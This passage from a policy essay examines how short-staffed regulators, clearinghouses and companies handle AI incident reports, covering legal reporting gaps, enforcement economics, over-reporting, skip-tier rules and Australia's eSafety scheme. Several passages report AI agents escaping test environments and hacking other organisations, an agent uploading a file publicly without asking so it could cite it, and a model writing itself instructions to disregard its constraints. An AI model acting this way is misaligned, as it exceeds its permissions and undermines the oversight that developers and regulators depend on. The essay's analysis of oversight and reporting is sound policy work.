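No federal law, however, requires developers to send incident reports to the FTC, so it learns of failures from complaints, the news and its own demands for documents. In 2025 it had roughly 1,200 staff and a budget of about $425 million, which also had to cover its work on mergers, fraud and privacy. It has long experience of suing companies over misleading claims, but working out why an AI agent broke into a network takes different skills.

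### Agents that escaped from tests

OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute gave these regulators a difficult case in July 2026, when each published an account of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people during capability tests. Schwab and colleagues say the institute recorded 19 such events in ten test runs. According to Reuters (December 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

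These were public disclosures. Because California keeps incident reports confidential, outsiders can't check whether either company also filed one there. Under the state's definition, it may not have had to:

| Part of California's definition | Would an agent hacking a network during a test qualify? |
|---|---|
| Tampering with or stealing model weights | Only if it led to death or injury |
| Catastrophic harm | Only with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage |
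| Loss of control | Only if it led to death or injury |
| Deceiving the developer to escape controls | Possibly, if this materially raised catastrophic risk and the test was not designed to provoke it |

An agent could break into several government networks without triggering California's reporting duty, as long as nobody was hurt and the agent didn't deceive its developer. New York's law will have the same gap when it takes effect. Large developers may mention such events in their summaries of the risks from using models internally, but they normally send these only every three months.

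A break-in is more likely to be reportable in the EU. It could qualify if it seriously harmed property or breached rights such as privacy, and the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But just reading a file on another organisation's server may not be serious enough, and the AI Office has not publicly defined the threshold.

The Commission responded slowly. By mid-October it had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month, about five months after the disclosures. The Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines only since 2 August, so it could not have used these powers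 at the time of the first disclosures. OpenAI may also argue that fines can't apply to the June access for which it apologised to Australia.

The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the AI Act's research exemption means the Act does not cover these tests at all. The exemption applies to research, testing or development on a model before the model goes on the market, but it excludes "testing in real world conditions".

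The companies can argue that they never meant to test in the real world. The Act's definition of real-world testing describes a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which doesn't fit an agent's unplanned escape well. The Commission could reply that a test is no longer confined to research once the agent has reached someone else's computer. The victim suffers the same break-in whether the developer planned it or not, and a company shouldn't gain an exemption by containing its agents badly.

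The exemption for work before release probably gives a developer little help if its model was already on sale. The 15 attorneys general described OpenAI's model as experimental, so OpenAI may have the stronger argument for that incident. If the exemption applies, regulators will have to rely on voluntary disclosure to learn of dangerous behaviour that appears before release, when preventing further harm is easiest.

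The FTC does not need to settle that question, because it is using its general power over unfair or deceptive business practices. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026).

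A subpoena can produce far more evidence than a short incident report, and the company can't decide that the event was too minor to mention. But the FTC must already know enough to ask, and lawyers can spend months arguing over which documents it may have. In this case, it could draw on what the companies had disclosed. A company that discloses less would be harder to investigate, which affects whether firms gain by reporting themselves. The FTC's legal theory also limits what it can fix. It can act if a company misled customers about its safeguards or treated them unfairly, but a developer that makes few promises and accidentally hacks a stranger's server is a less obvious target. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It must first obtain an order, then seek penalties if the company violates it.

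Legislators could close the gap by making every escape from a test reportable, but this might produce more reports than the AI Office or Cal OES could read. The UK institute's figures amount to almost two events per run. If one developer carried out 50 such runs a week at that rate, and each event took ten hours to review, a regulator would need 950 hours a week, or about 25 full-time staff, for that developer alone. The usual rate may be much lower, since the institute's ten runs may have been unusually troublesome. A less demanding rule would require developers to report promptly only when an agent gains access to someone else's system, and to submit a monthly count of the escapes they stopped before that point.

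## How scarce capacity changes what companies do

The staffing estimates so far mostly treat the number of reports as fixed, but companies can see roughly how many cases a regulator takes on and adapt. A company that expects little scrutiny may break more rules or keep quiet about its failures. One that fears blame may file reports with the police that it doesn't believe, and one that is short of reviewers may leave the checking to someone else. Researchers have studied these responses among criminals, banks and polluters, but have far less evidence about AI companies.

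### When violations outgrow enforcement

Suppose 100 firms could each gain 1 by breaking a rule, the sanction is 5, and the regulator can punish ten firms a year. It knows who the violators are and picks among them at random. If v firms violate, and v is more than ten, each expects to lose 5 × 10/v, or 50/v:

| Firms violating | Risk of a sanction | Expected sanction | Does violating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
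| 10 | 100% | 5 | No |
| 40 | 25% | 1.25 | No |
| 50 | 20% | 1 | Makes no difference |
| 60 | 17% | 0.83 | Yes |
| 100 | 10% | 0.5 | Yes |

If fewer than 50 of the 100 firms violate, the violators would do better to comply, so violations fall to zero. If more than 50 violate, the remaining firms would do better to violate too, so eventually all 100 do. Both outcomes are stable with the same firms, sanction and staff. The regulator looks busier when it is failing, because it punishes ten firms a year when all of them violate and none when all of them comply.

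Kleiman (2005) described this effect, called enforcement swamping, in *When Brute Force Fails*, a report on crime control for the US Department of Justice. In *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy blog, he compares it to a classroom. A teacher can give her full attention to one child who throws a spitball, but not if half the class is misbehaving, and the children learn this quickly. In *Preventing crime waves*, Bond and Hagerty (2009) found that several stable outcomes arise naturally when the state fixes its enforcement resources in advance.

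More staff can prevent the outcome in which all 100 firms violate. With capacity for C cases, each firm expects to lose 5C/100 when all of them violate, which exceeds the gain of 1 if C is above 20. A regulator that can handle 21 cases may therefore end up punishing nobody, because every firm complies. It may need the extra staff only temporarily, since capacity for ten cases a year is enough to keep firms compliant once they have started to comply. A sanction above 10 would also work in theory, but the law often caps fines.

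A regulator that can't hire anyone can instead announce the order in which it will punish violators. Kleiman's post gives an example with two people, Al and Bob, for whom complying costs $10 and the penalty is $15. The enforcer can punish only one person per round. If both violate, each expects to pay $7.50, which is less than the cost of complying, so neither complies. If the enforcer announces that it will punish Al when both violate, Al complies to avoid a certain $15 penalty. Bob is then the only possible violator, so he complies too.

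With 100 firms, the regulator could publish a ranked list and punish violators from the top down. The first ten firms would face certain punishment, so they would comply. The next ten would then be first in line, and so on. If every firm foresaw this, they would all comply at once. If each firm complied only after being punished, full compliance would take ten years and 100 punishments.

Kleiman and his co-author Beau Kilmer call this second version dynamic concentration. The regulator concentrates on a small group until that group complies, then uses the freed capacity to enlarge it. The abstract of their article, reprinted in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), contrasts this with random or "equal opportunity" enforcement.

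Kleiman cites two US programmes as signs that this is feasible: the HOPE scheme for people on probation and a crackdown on drug dealing in High Point that needed few arrests. But a later trial of HOPE's approach in four other states found little overall difference in new arrests, so the approach is harder to copy than the arithmetic suggests. Companies may respond better than people on probation because they employ staff to follow what regulators announce. Estimates by Blundell and colleagues support concentrating penalties on persistent polluters, but nobody seems to have tested a published order of priority on AI companies.

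Working down a ranked list of firms could fail if the firm at the top is a large AI developer that fights its case for three years and occupies the whole enforcement team. Every firm below it would be safe from enforcement until the case ended. The regulator would do better to start with cases it can finish quickly. It is also more likely to be swamped by the many small firms that sell "nudify" apps than by the few developers of frontier models, although one case against a frontier developer could use as much staff time as dozens against app makers.

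Priority also requires the regulator to know who has broken the rule. If it detects only a share d of violations, even the firm at the top of the list expects to lose 5d, so it gains by violating whenever d is below 20%. An order of priority therefore suits violations that anyone can see, such as failing to publish a required safety framework, but does little to deter failures that appear only in a company's own logs.

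### Why a company might stay silent

When a failure is hidden, the regulator depends on the company to report it. Kaplow and Shavell (1991) modeled the decision to report in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. Someone who has caused harm can report it and pay a sanction r. If they don't, the regulator inspects them with probability p, and they pay a larger sanction s if inspected. They report only if r is no more than p × s.

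If a firm has a 2% chance of being caught and faces a $1 million fine, staying silent costs it $20,000 on average, so it reports only if reporting costs less. If the regulator loses half its investigators and the chance of discovery falls to 1%, reporting has to cost less than $10,000. A regulator short of staff therefore has to be more lenient with firms that report themselves if it wants them to come forward.

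This leniency doesn't have to weaken deterrence. A firm that confesses and pays $20,000 loses as much, on average, as one that hides its violation and faces a 2% chance of a $1 million fine. The regulator also saves work because it doesn't have to look for firms that have already confessed. Suppose it oversees 1,000 firms, 300 of which break the rules, and each inspection costs $10,000. Inspecting 2% of all the firms costs $200,000. If the 300 violators report themselves, the regulator needs to inspect only 2% of the other 700, which costs $140,000.

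Companies can also report a serious incident as a minor one. Kaplow and Shavell extend the model to cover this, and their formula gives the following result if a minor incident carries a $5,000 sanction and a firm caught lying pays $1 million in total:

| What the firm reports | Sanction for reporting it | Chance of an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | 2% |
| A minor incident | $5,000 | 1.5% |
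| A serious incident | $20,000 | 0% |

A firm with a serious incident now expects to pay $20,000 whatever it reports, so it gains nothing by lying. To keep firms honest, the regulator inspects those that report little or nothing, not those that report the most serious incidents. A regulator of AI companies couldn't skip inspections after the most serious reports, because it has to investigate serious incidents to stop them from happening again. But if those investigations take up all of its staff, nobody checks the companies that report nothing, and it becomes safer for a company not to report.

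The model also assumes that the sanction is the only cost of reporting. A real company may also face lawsuits and bad publicity. Suppose that these would cost it $500,000 whether it confesses or the regulator finds out, and that the regulator doesn't fine firms that confess. Reporting then costs $500,000, and silence costs p × ($500,000 + the fine), where p is the chance of discovery. With California's maximum penalty of $1 million, the company should report only if it thinks that chance is at least one in three. With the EU's maximum of $300 million for a developer with a turnover of $10 billion, a chance of one in 600 would be enough. The Commission would probably impose much less than the maximum, but even if it imposed a tenth of that, a 1.6% chance would be enough.

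AI companies have been more open than this arithmetic suggests. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI flags new incidents of ‘concerning’ behavior*, reports that in September OpenAI published six accounts of its models misbehaving during training or evaluation. In one, an agent worked out an answer with code and then, without asking the user, uploaded a file to the public internet so that it would have a source to cite. In another, an unreleased model wrote itself instructions to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI also introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing such cases. The agents in the July disclosures had gone further, as OpenAI's had hacked the AI startup Hugging Face and Anthropic's had hacked three organisations.

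The model can explain the July disclosures, because a hacked company may discover the hack and disclose it. It doesn't explain the six September accounts, most of which outsiders could hardly have discovered. OpenAI said that people outside the companies need such evidence to decide how AI development should proceed. Publishing fairly mild cases may also have done it little harm. Since OpenAI chose what to publish, readers can't tell from the six accounts how many others it withheld.

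Disclosure may now look riskier to companies. After July, the FTC demanded documents and testimony, and the European Commission prepared formal investigations. These actions may well be justified, but other companies will notice which firms the regulators pursued. Unless regulators also look for undisclosed incidents, the safest course for a competitor is to disclose less.

### Why a company might report too much

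A company has different incentives when it reports a customer than when it reports itself. A false report about a customer costs it almost nothing, while a missed case can lead to a fine or a lawsuit. The company may therefore report its users too often and itself too rarely.

Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled this for banks, which must report customers they suspect of money laundering. In his model, if the government prosecutes a customer whom the bank didn't report, it fines the bank, but it never fines a bank for reporting an honest customer. The bank can't convey everything it knows in a short report, so the government mostly learns only whether the bank filed one.

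Suppose 100 of a bank's 10,000 transfers are money laundering, and its checks classify 90% of transfers correctly. The bank flags 90 laundering transfers and 990 honest ones. If it reports only these, one report in 12 is right. The other 8,920 transfers include ten that are laundering. If investigators catch one of the ten, the bank's average risk of a fine is one in 8,920 for each transfer it doesn't report. If a report costs $20, the bank will leave these transfers unreported as long as the fine is below about $178,000. Above that, it is cheaper to report all 10,000, but the government then learns no more about which transfers are laundering than if the bank had reported none.

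Fines can also be too low. If checking costs 50 cents per transfer, the bank spends about $26,600 on checks and reports and avoids nine fines on average. If the fine is below about $3,000, the bank would do better not to check at all. As fines rise, prosecutions therefore first increase and then fall back to where they started. Takáts calls this the "information Laffer curve", after the idea that very high tax rates can reduce tax revenue.

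A shortage of competent reviewers makes over-reporting more likely. If the bank's checks were right only 80% of the time, it would start reporting everything at a fine of about $79,000. Adding government investigators can have the same effect, because they find more of the cases the bank missed. If they caught 20% of unreported launderers instead of 10%, the fine at which the bank starts reporting everything would fall from $178,000 to $89,000. Takáts concludes that fines should go down when the government investigates more, even if it does so because the crime has become more harmful.

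US data from the period fit the theory. Fines and restitution for money laundering rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and AmSouth Bank later had to pay $50 million for failing to file reports. Banks' filings grew by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Yet prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, although estimates of the amount laundered hardly changed. One bank even reported Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate. In 2005 FinCEN, the US clearinghouse for these reports, worried that banks were filing "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

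This is only suggestive, since prosecutors may have had other reasons to bring fewer cases. But the US government has come to a similar view. Companies filed a record 4.1 million reports in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). Reviewing each one for an hour would take about 2,000 full-time staff. PYMNTS quotes Treasury officials as saying that the perceived duty to file every borderline case had "flooded the system with noise". In April 2026, FinCEN proposed changing how it judges banks. Officials said the existing system too often measured success by the volume of reports and paperwork, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* (2026).

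Evidence from Italy is mixed. In *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?*, dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues (2022) studied reports from 2009 to 2012, after Italy had told banks to rely more on their own judgement of risk. They concluded that false alarms had probably increased, but also that banks had missed fewer launderers. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) compared banks' reports before and after inspections. They could also compare inspected banks with others, which makes their study better evidence about inspections. Inspected banks reported more, especially if the authority followed up, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This doesn't refute Takáts, who wrote about fines for missed cases, because an inspector can look at how a bank decides and object to careless reports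 as well as missing ones.

### When everyone has to report

Some US states require every adult to report suspected child abuse, while others limit this duty to certain professions. *Universal mandatory reporting policies and the odds of identifying child physical abuse* (Ho, Gross and Bettencourt, 2017) compared the two groups using data on 204,414 children reported as physically abused in 2013. States with a universal duty did not have higher rates of reports or of confirmed reports. But an individual report was less likely to be confirmed in those states, and this effect was almost twice as large for reports from non-professionals.

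In *Examining Mandated Reporting Policies and Reports Rates and Likelihood of Substantiation*, Rosenberg, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no direct link between a universal duty to report child abuse and either the number of reports or the chance that investigators confirm one. Penalties for failing to report made no measurable difference either. So a universal duty probably doesn't help find more abused children, and it is now less clear that it hides real cases among false reports.

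The effect on a short-staffed agency can be worse than these averages suggest. Pennsylvania greatly widened its reporting duty after the Penn State abuse scandal. Raz, in *Preventing Child Abuse*, writes that the change inundated Philadelphia's hotline, leading to long waits and unanswered calls. Raz adds that doctors, whose reports are more often right than other people's, sometimes stay silent because they don't trust child protection services to respond well. An overloaded agency may therefore receive fewer reports from doctors even as it receives more from other people.

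Among AI companies, over-reporting is clearest in child-abuse reports. Amazon's million unusable reports and Meta's "trash" tips look like the over-reporting Takáts describes, though a badly chosen threshold and software faults also contributed. Companies have not referred violent threats in such large numbers so far; OpenAI sent only about 200 referrals in a quarter. That could change if courts make companies pay for threats they failed to report.

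### Leaving the work to somebody else

A company can save money by letting a higher tier check its reports. Suppose software flags 10,000 files and the company's staff could review each in ten minutes, or about 1,700 hours in total. If the company sends the files unread, a clearinghouse that can't see the company's logs might need 30 minutes for each, or 5,000 hours in total.

Takáts suggests charging a fee for each report, because every extra report makes the others less informative. In this example, if staff cost $60 an hour and a review would leave 200 reports worth sending, a fee of just over $10 would make reviewing cheaper than forwarding everything. The government could return the money to the industry as a whole, so the fee would change companies' incentives without raising their average costs. He also proposes a period without fines for banks that report well.

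A fee on reports of threats to life would be risky because it would give companies a reason not to report a frightening but doubtful case. A fee makes more sense for software-generated bulk reports. The clearinghouse could also reward careful reporting by refunding the fee for any report with all the required details, even if the suspicion proved wrong.

Companies can also save money by employing too few reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that "cannot keep up" with disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages. This is evidence of a shortage, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had cut the team or kept it small because the police were busy. If the team was overwhelmed while OpenAI sent the police only about 200 cases a quarter, the company probably wasn't forwarding flagged messages without review. The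 unread messages would then have stayed inside the company, where no outside body could count them.

Defining a reportable event more narrowly reduces both the review work and the number of reports. The developer often has some control over the definition, such as when it judges whether a threat is "imminent" or whether a near miss undermines its earlier safety case. Similar judgements can vary widely between schools. *Institutional Variation in Child Maltreatment Reporting*, a study of Michigan public schools from 2017 to 2024, found that some schools reported almost none of their pupils' families to child protection services, while others reported more than half of their pupils between kindergarten and fifth grade. Large differences remained after adjusting for the pupils' risk.

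If schools in one state can differ this much, two AI developers could easily send very different numbers of reports about similar failures. A regulator that treated the one with more reports as the more dangerous would encourage both to define incidents narrowly. There is no proof that AI companies have narrowed their definitions to save work, and OpenAI's recent changes mostly widened its criteria. It loosened its criteria for police referrals, and its framework for misbehaving models covers agents that act without authorisation, even if nobody is hurt. But Rijo observes that OpenAI's promised safety report leaves the company to decide which findings are "meaningful".

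### Which shortage produces which response

The response depends on where the staff are missing. A shortage of investigators at the regulator lowers the chance of discovery, which encourages violations and silence. A shortage of reviewers at the company leads to unread or unchecked flags. The effects of shortages at the clearinghouse and the police are less certain:

| Who is short of staff | What companies may do | Evidence from AI companies | Evidence from elsewhere |
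|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Break more rules; hide their own failures | No clear case; OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed some failures voluntarily | Models of crime and self-reporting; US polluters respond to expected penalties |
| The company's own review team | Leave flags unread, or forward them unchecked | OpenAI's small team; Amazon's unchecked matches | Takáts's model of banks with less accurate checks |
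| Clearinghouse | Keep sending poor reports because nobody sends them back | Eight companies improved their child-abuse reports after NCMEC and a Senate committee pressed them | US banks' filings kept growing for two decades after FinCEN's warning |
| Police or another investigating agency | Stop sending reports that seem pointless | None; OpenAI loosened its criteria | Some doctors don't report abuse because they distrust the agency's response |

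Even the AI evidence in the table mostly shows how companies behaved, not that a shortage caused the behavior. Amazon, for example, could easily have afforded the reviewers it later used. Shortages elsewhere may still have mattered, because a better-staffed clearinghouse might have noticed the problem after the first thousand reports and told Amazon to stop.

A clearinghouse could test some of this at little cost. About 300 companies send reports to NCMEC's CyberTipline. NCMEC could randomly choose 150 and tell them that it will check a sample of their reports every month and return the poor ones. It could then compare their later reports with those of the other 150. If the checked companies sent fewer but better reports, that would be good evidence that a lack of checking was part of the problem. The test would be much weaker for frontier developers, because there are too few to divide into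 groups.

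## Which harms should skip tiers

Ayres and Braithwaite thought regulators should start at the base of the enforcement pyramid. *Really responsive regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) collected the objections to this, drawing partly on fifty interviews with officials who enforced British rules on matters such as fishing, pesticides and fly-tipping.

One objection to starting with advice is that a regulator may not get the chance to try something harsher later. After a catastrophe it's too late, so for catastrophic risks the regulator may have to start near the top tier.

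Another objection is that some firms don't respond to persuasion. Baldwin and Black point out that competition or an industry's culture can influence a firm far more than its regulator does. If most of the firms causing a problem ignore advice, advising them first wastes staff time. Sellers of nudify apps may be an example, because following the advice would leave them with no product. Braithwaite later accepted part of this objection. If talks failed, he would penalise calculating firms and revoke the licences of incompetent ones.

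Moving back down the pyramid is also difficult. Punishment can damage the relationship that persuasion depends on, so the effects of a mistaken step up last. Wrongly escalating a harm report can also do lasting damage. Nobody can undo an armed police visit to a novelist mistaken for a threat, whereas a company can reopen a complaint it wrongly closed.

Baldwin and Black also explain that agencies often fail to escalate at all, sometimes because they lack the powers, political support or evidence. In some cases, British fisheries inspectors would send a written warning only if their evidence was good enough for court, so a warning took almost as much work as a prosecution. Reports that start at a low tier can easily stay there. A skip rule prevents this by setting in advance which harms start higher, so reviewers don't have to decide under pressure.

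### Tests for a skip rule

An earlier example compared a developer that needs one hour per complaint with a regulator that needs 20. More generally, suppose the company spends c hours on each report and resolves a share r of them, while the higher tier needs C hours for each report it gets. Starting with the company saves r × C − c hours per report. But the unresolved reports reach the higher tier late, and each delay does harm D, measured in the staff hours it would take to prevent an equal harm elsewhere. Skipping the company is better if

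(1 − r) × D > r × C − c

If the company resolves 80% of complaints, D still has to exceed 75 hours. Five tests help identify the reports for which skipping tiers is worthwhile.

**The harm is imminent and irreversible.** This makes D large. Both conditions matter. A wrongful account ban takes effect at once, but the company can lift it. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may be hard to reverse, but waiting another week usually makes little difference.

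**When the company is the suspected cause**, it has a reason to close valid complaints, which lowers r. If the company properly resolves only 10% of reports, starting with it saves one hour per report, and skipping it is better if D exceeds about 1.1 hours.

**The company has no power to act.** If r is below c/C (5% in this example), starting with the company takes more staff time than it saves, so the report should skip the company even if the delay is harmless.

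**Delay can destroy evidence.** If the company deletes its logs after a month, the higher tier may need far more than 20 hours to establish what happened, or may never do so. Sometimes a regulator can solve this with less effort than skipping tiers by ordering the company to keep the logs while the regulator handles the complaint.

**The reporter can't safely use the lower tier.** An employee may fear dismissal, and a child's abuser may read the child's messages. The formula doesn't cover these cases, because often nobody will report the harm if they can't skip the tier.

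All five also require that the higher tier be able to act in time. If a platform answers within a day and the regulator has a 30-day backlog, a victim who skips the platform may have her image online for an extra month. Reporting to both at once avoids this delay, and usually makes sense unless the company might use the warning to hide evidence.

### Australia's eSafety scheme

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, already uses different routes for different harms. eSafety will investigate the cyberbullying of a child or the abuse of an adult only after somebody has reported it to the platform. People can report intimate images shared without consent, including AI-made fakes, straight to the regulator, unless someone is blackmailing them. They can also report illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material or terrorist videos, directly.

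eSafety's *LOG 183 Document Set* (2026) shows what happened to the complaints in the year to June 2025:

| Type of harm | Where to report first | Valid complaints | Met the legal threshold | Formal removal notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberbullying of a child | Platform | 3,173 | 1,389 (44%) | 2 |
| Abuse of an adult | Platform | 3,407 | 123 (4%) | 6 |
| Intimate images | eSafety, unless there is blackmail | 5,655 | 4,636 (82%) | 1 |
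| Illegal or restricted content | eSafety | 19,704 | Not given | 8 |

The legal definitions probably explain most of the difference between 4% and 82%. An intimate-image complaint qualifies if somebody shared the image, or threatened to, without the person's consent. For adult abuse, investigators have to conclude that the sender probably intended serious harm. If reading a complaint takes half an hour, eSafety spends about 14 hours for each adult-abuse case that qualifies, but under 40 minutes for each intimate-image case. A skip rule therefore uses much less staff time if it depends on a fact that is quick to check.

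Reports that skip the platform rarely lead to a formal order. eSafety issued 17 removal notices that year, compared with about 3,000 informal notifications. Informal notifications may work because platforms know a removal notice could follow, as Ayres and Braithwaite would predict.

The exception for blackmail is harder to follow. eSafety sends blackmailed children to the Australian Centre to Counter Child Exploitation, which the federal police lead, and tells adults to report to the platforms where the blackmailer contacted them. This is probably because its power to remove images does little until the blackmailer posts one. But many victims report to eSafety anyway. Of the 3,930 complaints it received about intimate images in the second half of 2025, more than 2,000 were about sexual extortion. Frightened people won't look up which body handles their case, so whichever one they contact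 should forward the report to the right place.

Schools can also become an unofficial lowest tier, and they have a reason to settle incidents quietly. In June 2025, as reports of deepfakes doubled, eSafety (2025) urged Australian schools to report deepfake incidents to the authorities.

### Exceptions for individual cases

According to Tasmania Police, until this year victims of cyberbullying or adult abuse had to complain to the platform and give it 48 hours to remove the material before turning to the regulator. The Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), a draft published in September, cut this to 24 hours. It also let the regulator waive the platform complaint if the platform has no working complaints system or if complaining would foreseeably risk further harm. If somebody reposts the material within six months of a removal notice, the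 victim doesn't have to complain to the platform again, even if it is now cropped or a screenshot.

These exceptions closely match the tests for a company that can't act and for a reporter who can't safely complain to it. They also let a person skip the platform without moving the whole category of harm to the regulator. But somebody has to decide each waiver, and if that takes three days, the victim would have been better off waiting 24 hours for the platform.

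Parliament amended the bill and passed it on 25 November, according to ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026). Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties* reports that new powers are already in effect, including notices against apps and websites that people mainly use to make fake nudes.

Even a willing regulator may lack the right power. When X users were using Grok to undress people in images, eSafety could seek the removal of individual images of adults. eSafety's *LOG 187 Document Set* (2026) explains that it couldn't use its codes on unlawful material against the wider problem of adult images, because those codes covered only the sexual exploitation of children. The new notices may not help either, because most people probably use Grok for other things. The Act's broader duty of care covers AI chatbots, with fines of up to 5%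 of global revenue, but in the September draft it would not start until a year after the bill became law.

### Eight harms compared

The table applies the tests to eight kinds of harm. "Company" here means the AI developer or the platform.

| Harm | Main reasons to skip the company | Who should hear first | Can they act in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent violence | Irreversible; a company can't stop an attacker | Police | Usually, if the report identifies a person and a place |
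| Child sexual abuse | Irreversible; a company can't rescue a child | Clearinghouse, or police if a child is in immediate danger | For urgent cases; the rest may wait |
| Intimate images | Copies spread quickly | Platform and regulator together | Only if the regulator answers within days |
| Suicide risk | Irreversible; a company can't visit the user | Crisis service or a trusted person; emergency services if an attempt is under way | Depends on knowing where the user is |
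| Fraud | Money soon becomes unrecoverable | The victim's bank, then police | The bank often can; police seldom can |
| Discrimination | The company is the suspected cause | Company for one decision; regulator for a pattern | Usually, because a short delay matters less |
| Biological or cyber misuse | Possibly catastrophic; the developer can't see what the user does next | A specialist security agency | Only if it has experts on call |
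| Loss of control of a model | The company is the suspected cause; logs may disappear | Developer's emergency team and regulator together | The developer can; regulators may lack the specialists |

The last column changes several of the answers. Fraud is urgent, so reports should go first to the bank, which can freeze a payment while the police are still recording the complaint. The AI company should also be told, because it can ban the fraudster, though a ban won't return the money.

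Discrimination is a grave harm, but not every complaint about it needs to skip tiers. Suppose an AI hiring tool rejects a woman because of her sex. The employer can reconsider her application faster than any regulator can. But she can't see how the tool treated other applicants, and the employer has a reason not to check. A request to reconsider one application should therefore start with the employer, while evidence that the tool rejects women more often than men should go straight to the regulator.

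Child sexual abuse needs a skip rule partly because some companies do nothing with reports. eSafety's *Log 207 Document Set* (2026) found that the companion apps Chai and Nomi did not report child abuse material to police or child protection organisations. Nomi and another app, Chub AI, had no dedicated trust and safety staff, so a complaint to a company like these may reach nobody. Even well-run companies can't search for a child, which is why US law makes them report to the CyberTipline.

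For biological and cyber misuse, the developer may be the only one who sees the warning, but it can't see whether harm follows. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* for reporting before anyone has confirmed harm if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its result. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, whose rules require countries to report even a single case of smallpox. This works because smallpox is rare and doctors can identify it. A user asking about toxins would be a poor trigger for an AI report because students do that every day. Requiring a report only when a model gives a user working instructions for a nerve agent would produce far fewer reports.

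### Suicide risk

When a chatbot user seems suicidal, the company can suggest a crisis line, alert a parent or another contact, or send the police. These options differ in how much they rely on the user's cooperation and in how much damage a mistake does.

Referring users to crisis services is the safest default. OpenAI has ChatGPT show local crisis resources, encourage users to contact professionals or people they love, and direct them to emergency help in the most serious cases. A false alarm does little harm because the user can ignore the referral, though a user in real danger can ignore it too. According to eSafety, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi didn't direct users to crisis support when they detected self-harm in a prompt.

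Parents can do more, because they can take away pills and stay in the room. If OpenAI's software and reviewers detect possible acute distress in a teenager with a linked account, the company may alert the parents, sharing only what they need to keep the teenager safe. But in a campaign group's test, ChatGPT almost never sent the alert. Parents can also be the cause of the distress. A girl who tells a chatbot that her father hits her could be in more danger after he gets the alert, so reviewers need to read enough of the conversation to rule out a parent as the cause.

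Adults can avoid that problem by choosing the contact themselves. In April 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that would let them do so. The user has agreed in advance, and a friend is likely to be gentler than a stranger. But the feature protects only people who set it up, and isolated people may have nobody to name.

Police can find a user and force entry, which matters if the user has already taken an overdose. But their arrival can frighten a person in crisis, and users who expect a police visit may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts. Police also couldn't visit everyone at risk. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 people a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT. Spending three hours on each would occupy nearly 40,000 full-time officers. Most of these people aren't in immediate danger, but visiting just 1% of them would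 still take almost 400 officers.

A sensible order would be to contact a crisis service first and then a suitable parent or chosen contact. But the company should call emergency services at once if a suicide attempt is under way, or if one seems imminent and nobody else can reach the user. An ambulance or mental health team should usually respond instead of the police where one is available.

If the chatbot encouraged the user, the conversation is also grounds for a complaint about the product. The emergency service needs the user's location within minutes, while the regulator needs the model version and the full conversation but can wait until the next day. A company that treats both as a single report may close it once the user is safe, even though the model is still encouraging other people.

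### Staff who need to bypass their employer

If a developer loses control of a model, outsiders may see nothing. Employees are most likely to know, and they may have to report their own managers. Delay also gives the company time to delete logs or retrain the model, which could destroy evidence.

The employee should normally alert the company's emergency team as well, because only the developer can shut down the model within minutes. The outside channel matters if managers then do nothing or tell the employee to keep quiet.

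The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 cover only employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not retaliate against these employees for telling the state's attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for their reports. An engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on more general laws.

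The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive explicitly lets workers, including contractors, skip their employer and report breaches of many EU laws directly to an authority. It protects them for going to the press only if the authority failed to act in time, if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent, or if an official report would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. The AI Act extends this protection to breaches of its own rules. The main gap is that a frightening event may not break any rule. If the Act's research exemption covers an agent that escapes from a test, an employee who reports the escape may find it harder to show a breach.

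Leaving out the reporter's name protects them very little if only six people could open the log they reported. The authority could protect the reporter better by asking the company for a month of logs from several teams, so that the request doesn't reveal which log prompted it.

A staff channel would take little investigator time compared with public complaints. If the leading developers employed 10,000 people and one in 200 made a report each year, there would be 50 reports. At 40 hours each, these would occupy about one full-time investigator, though it would be difficult to find one who can understand the logs.

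### Eight criteria and ten incidents

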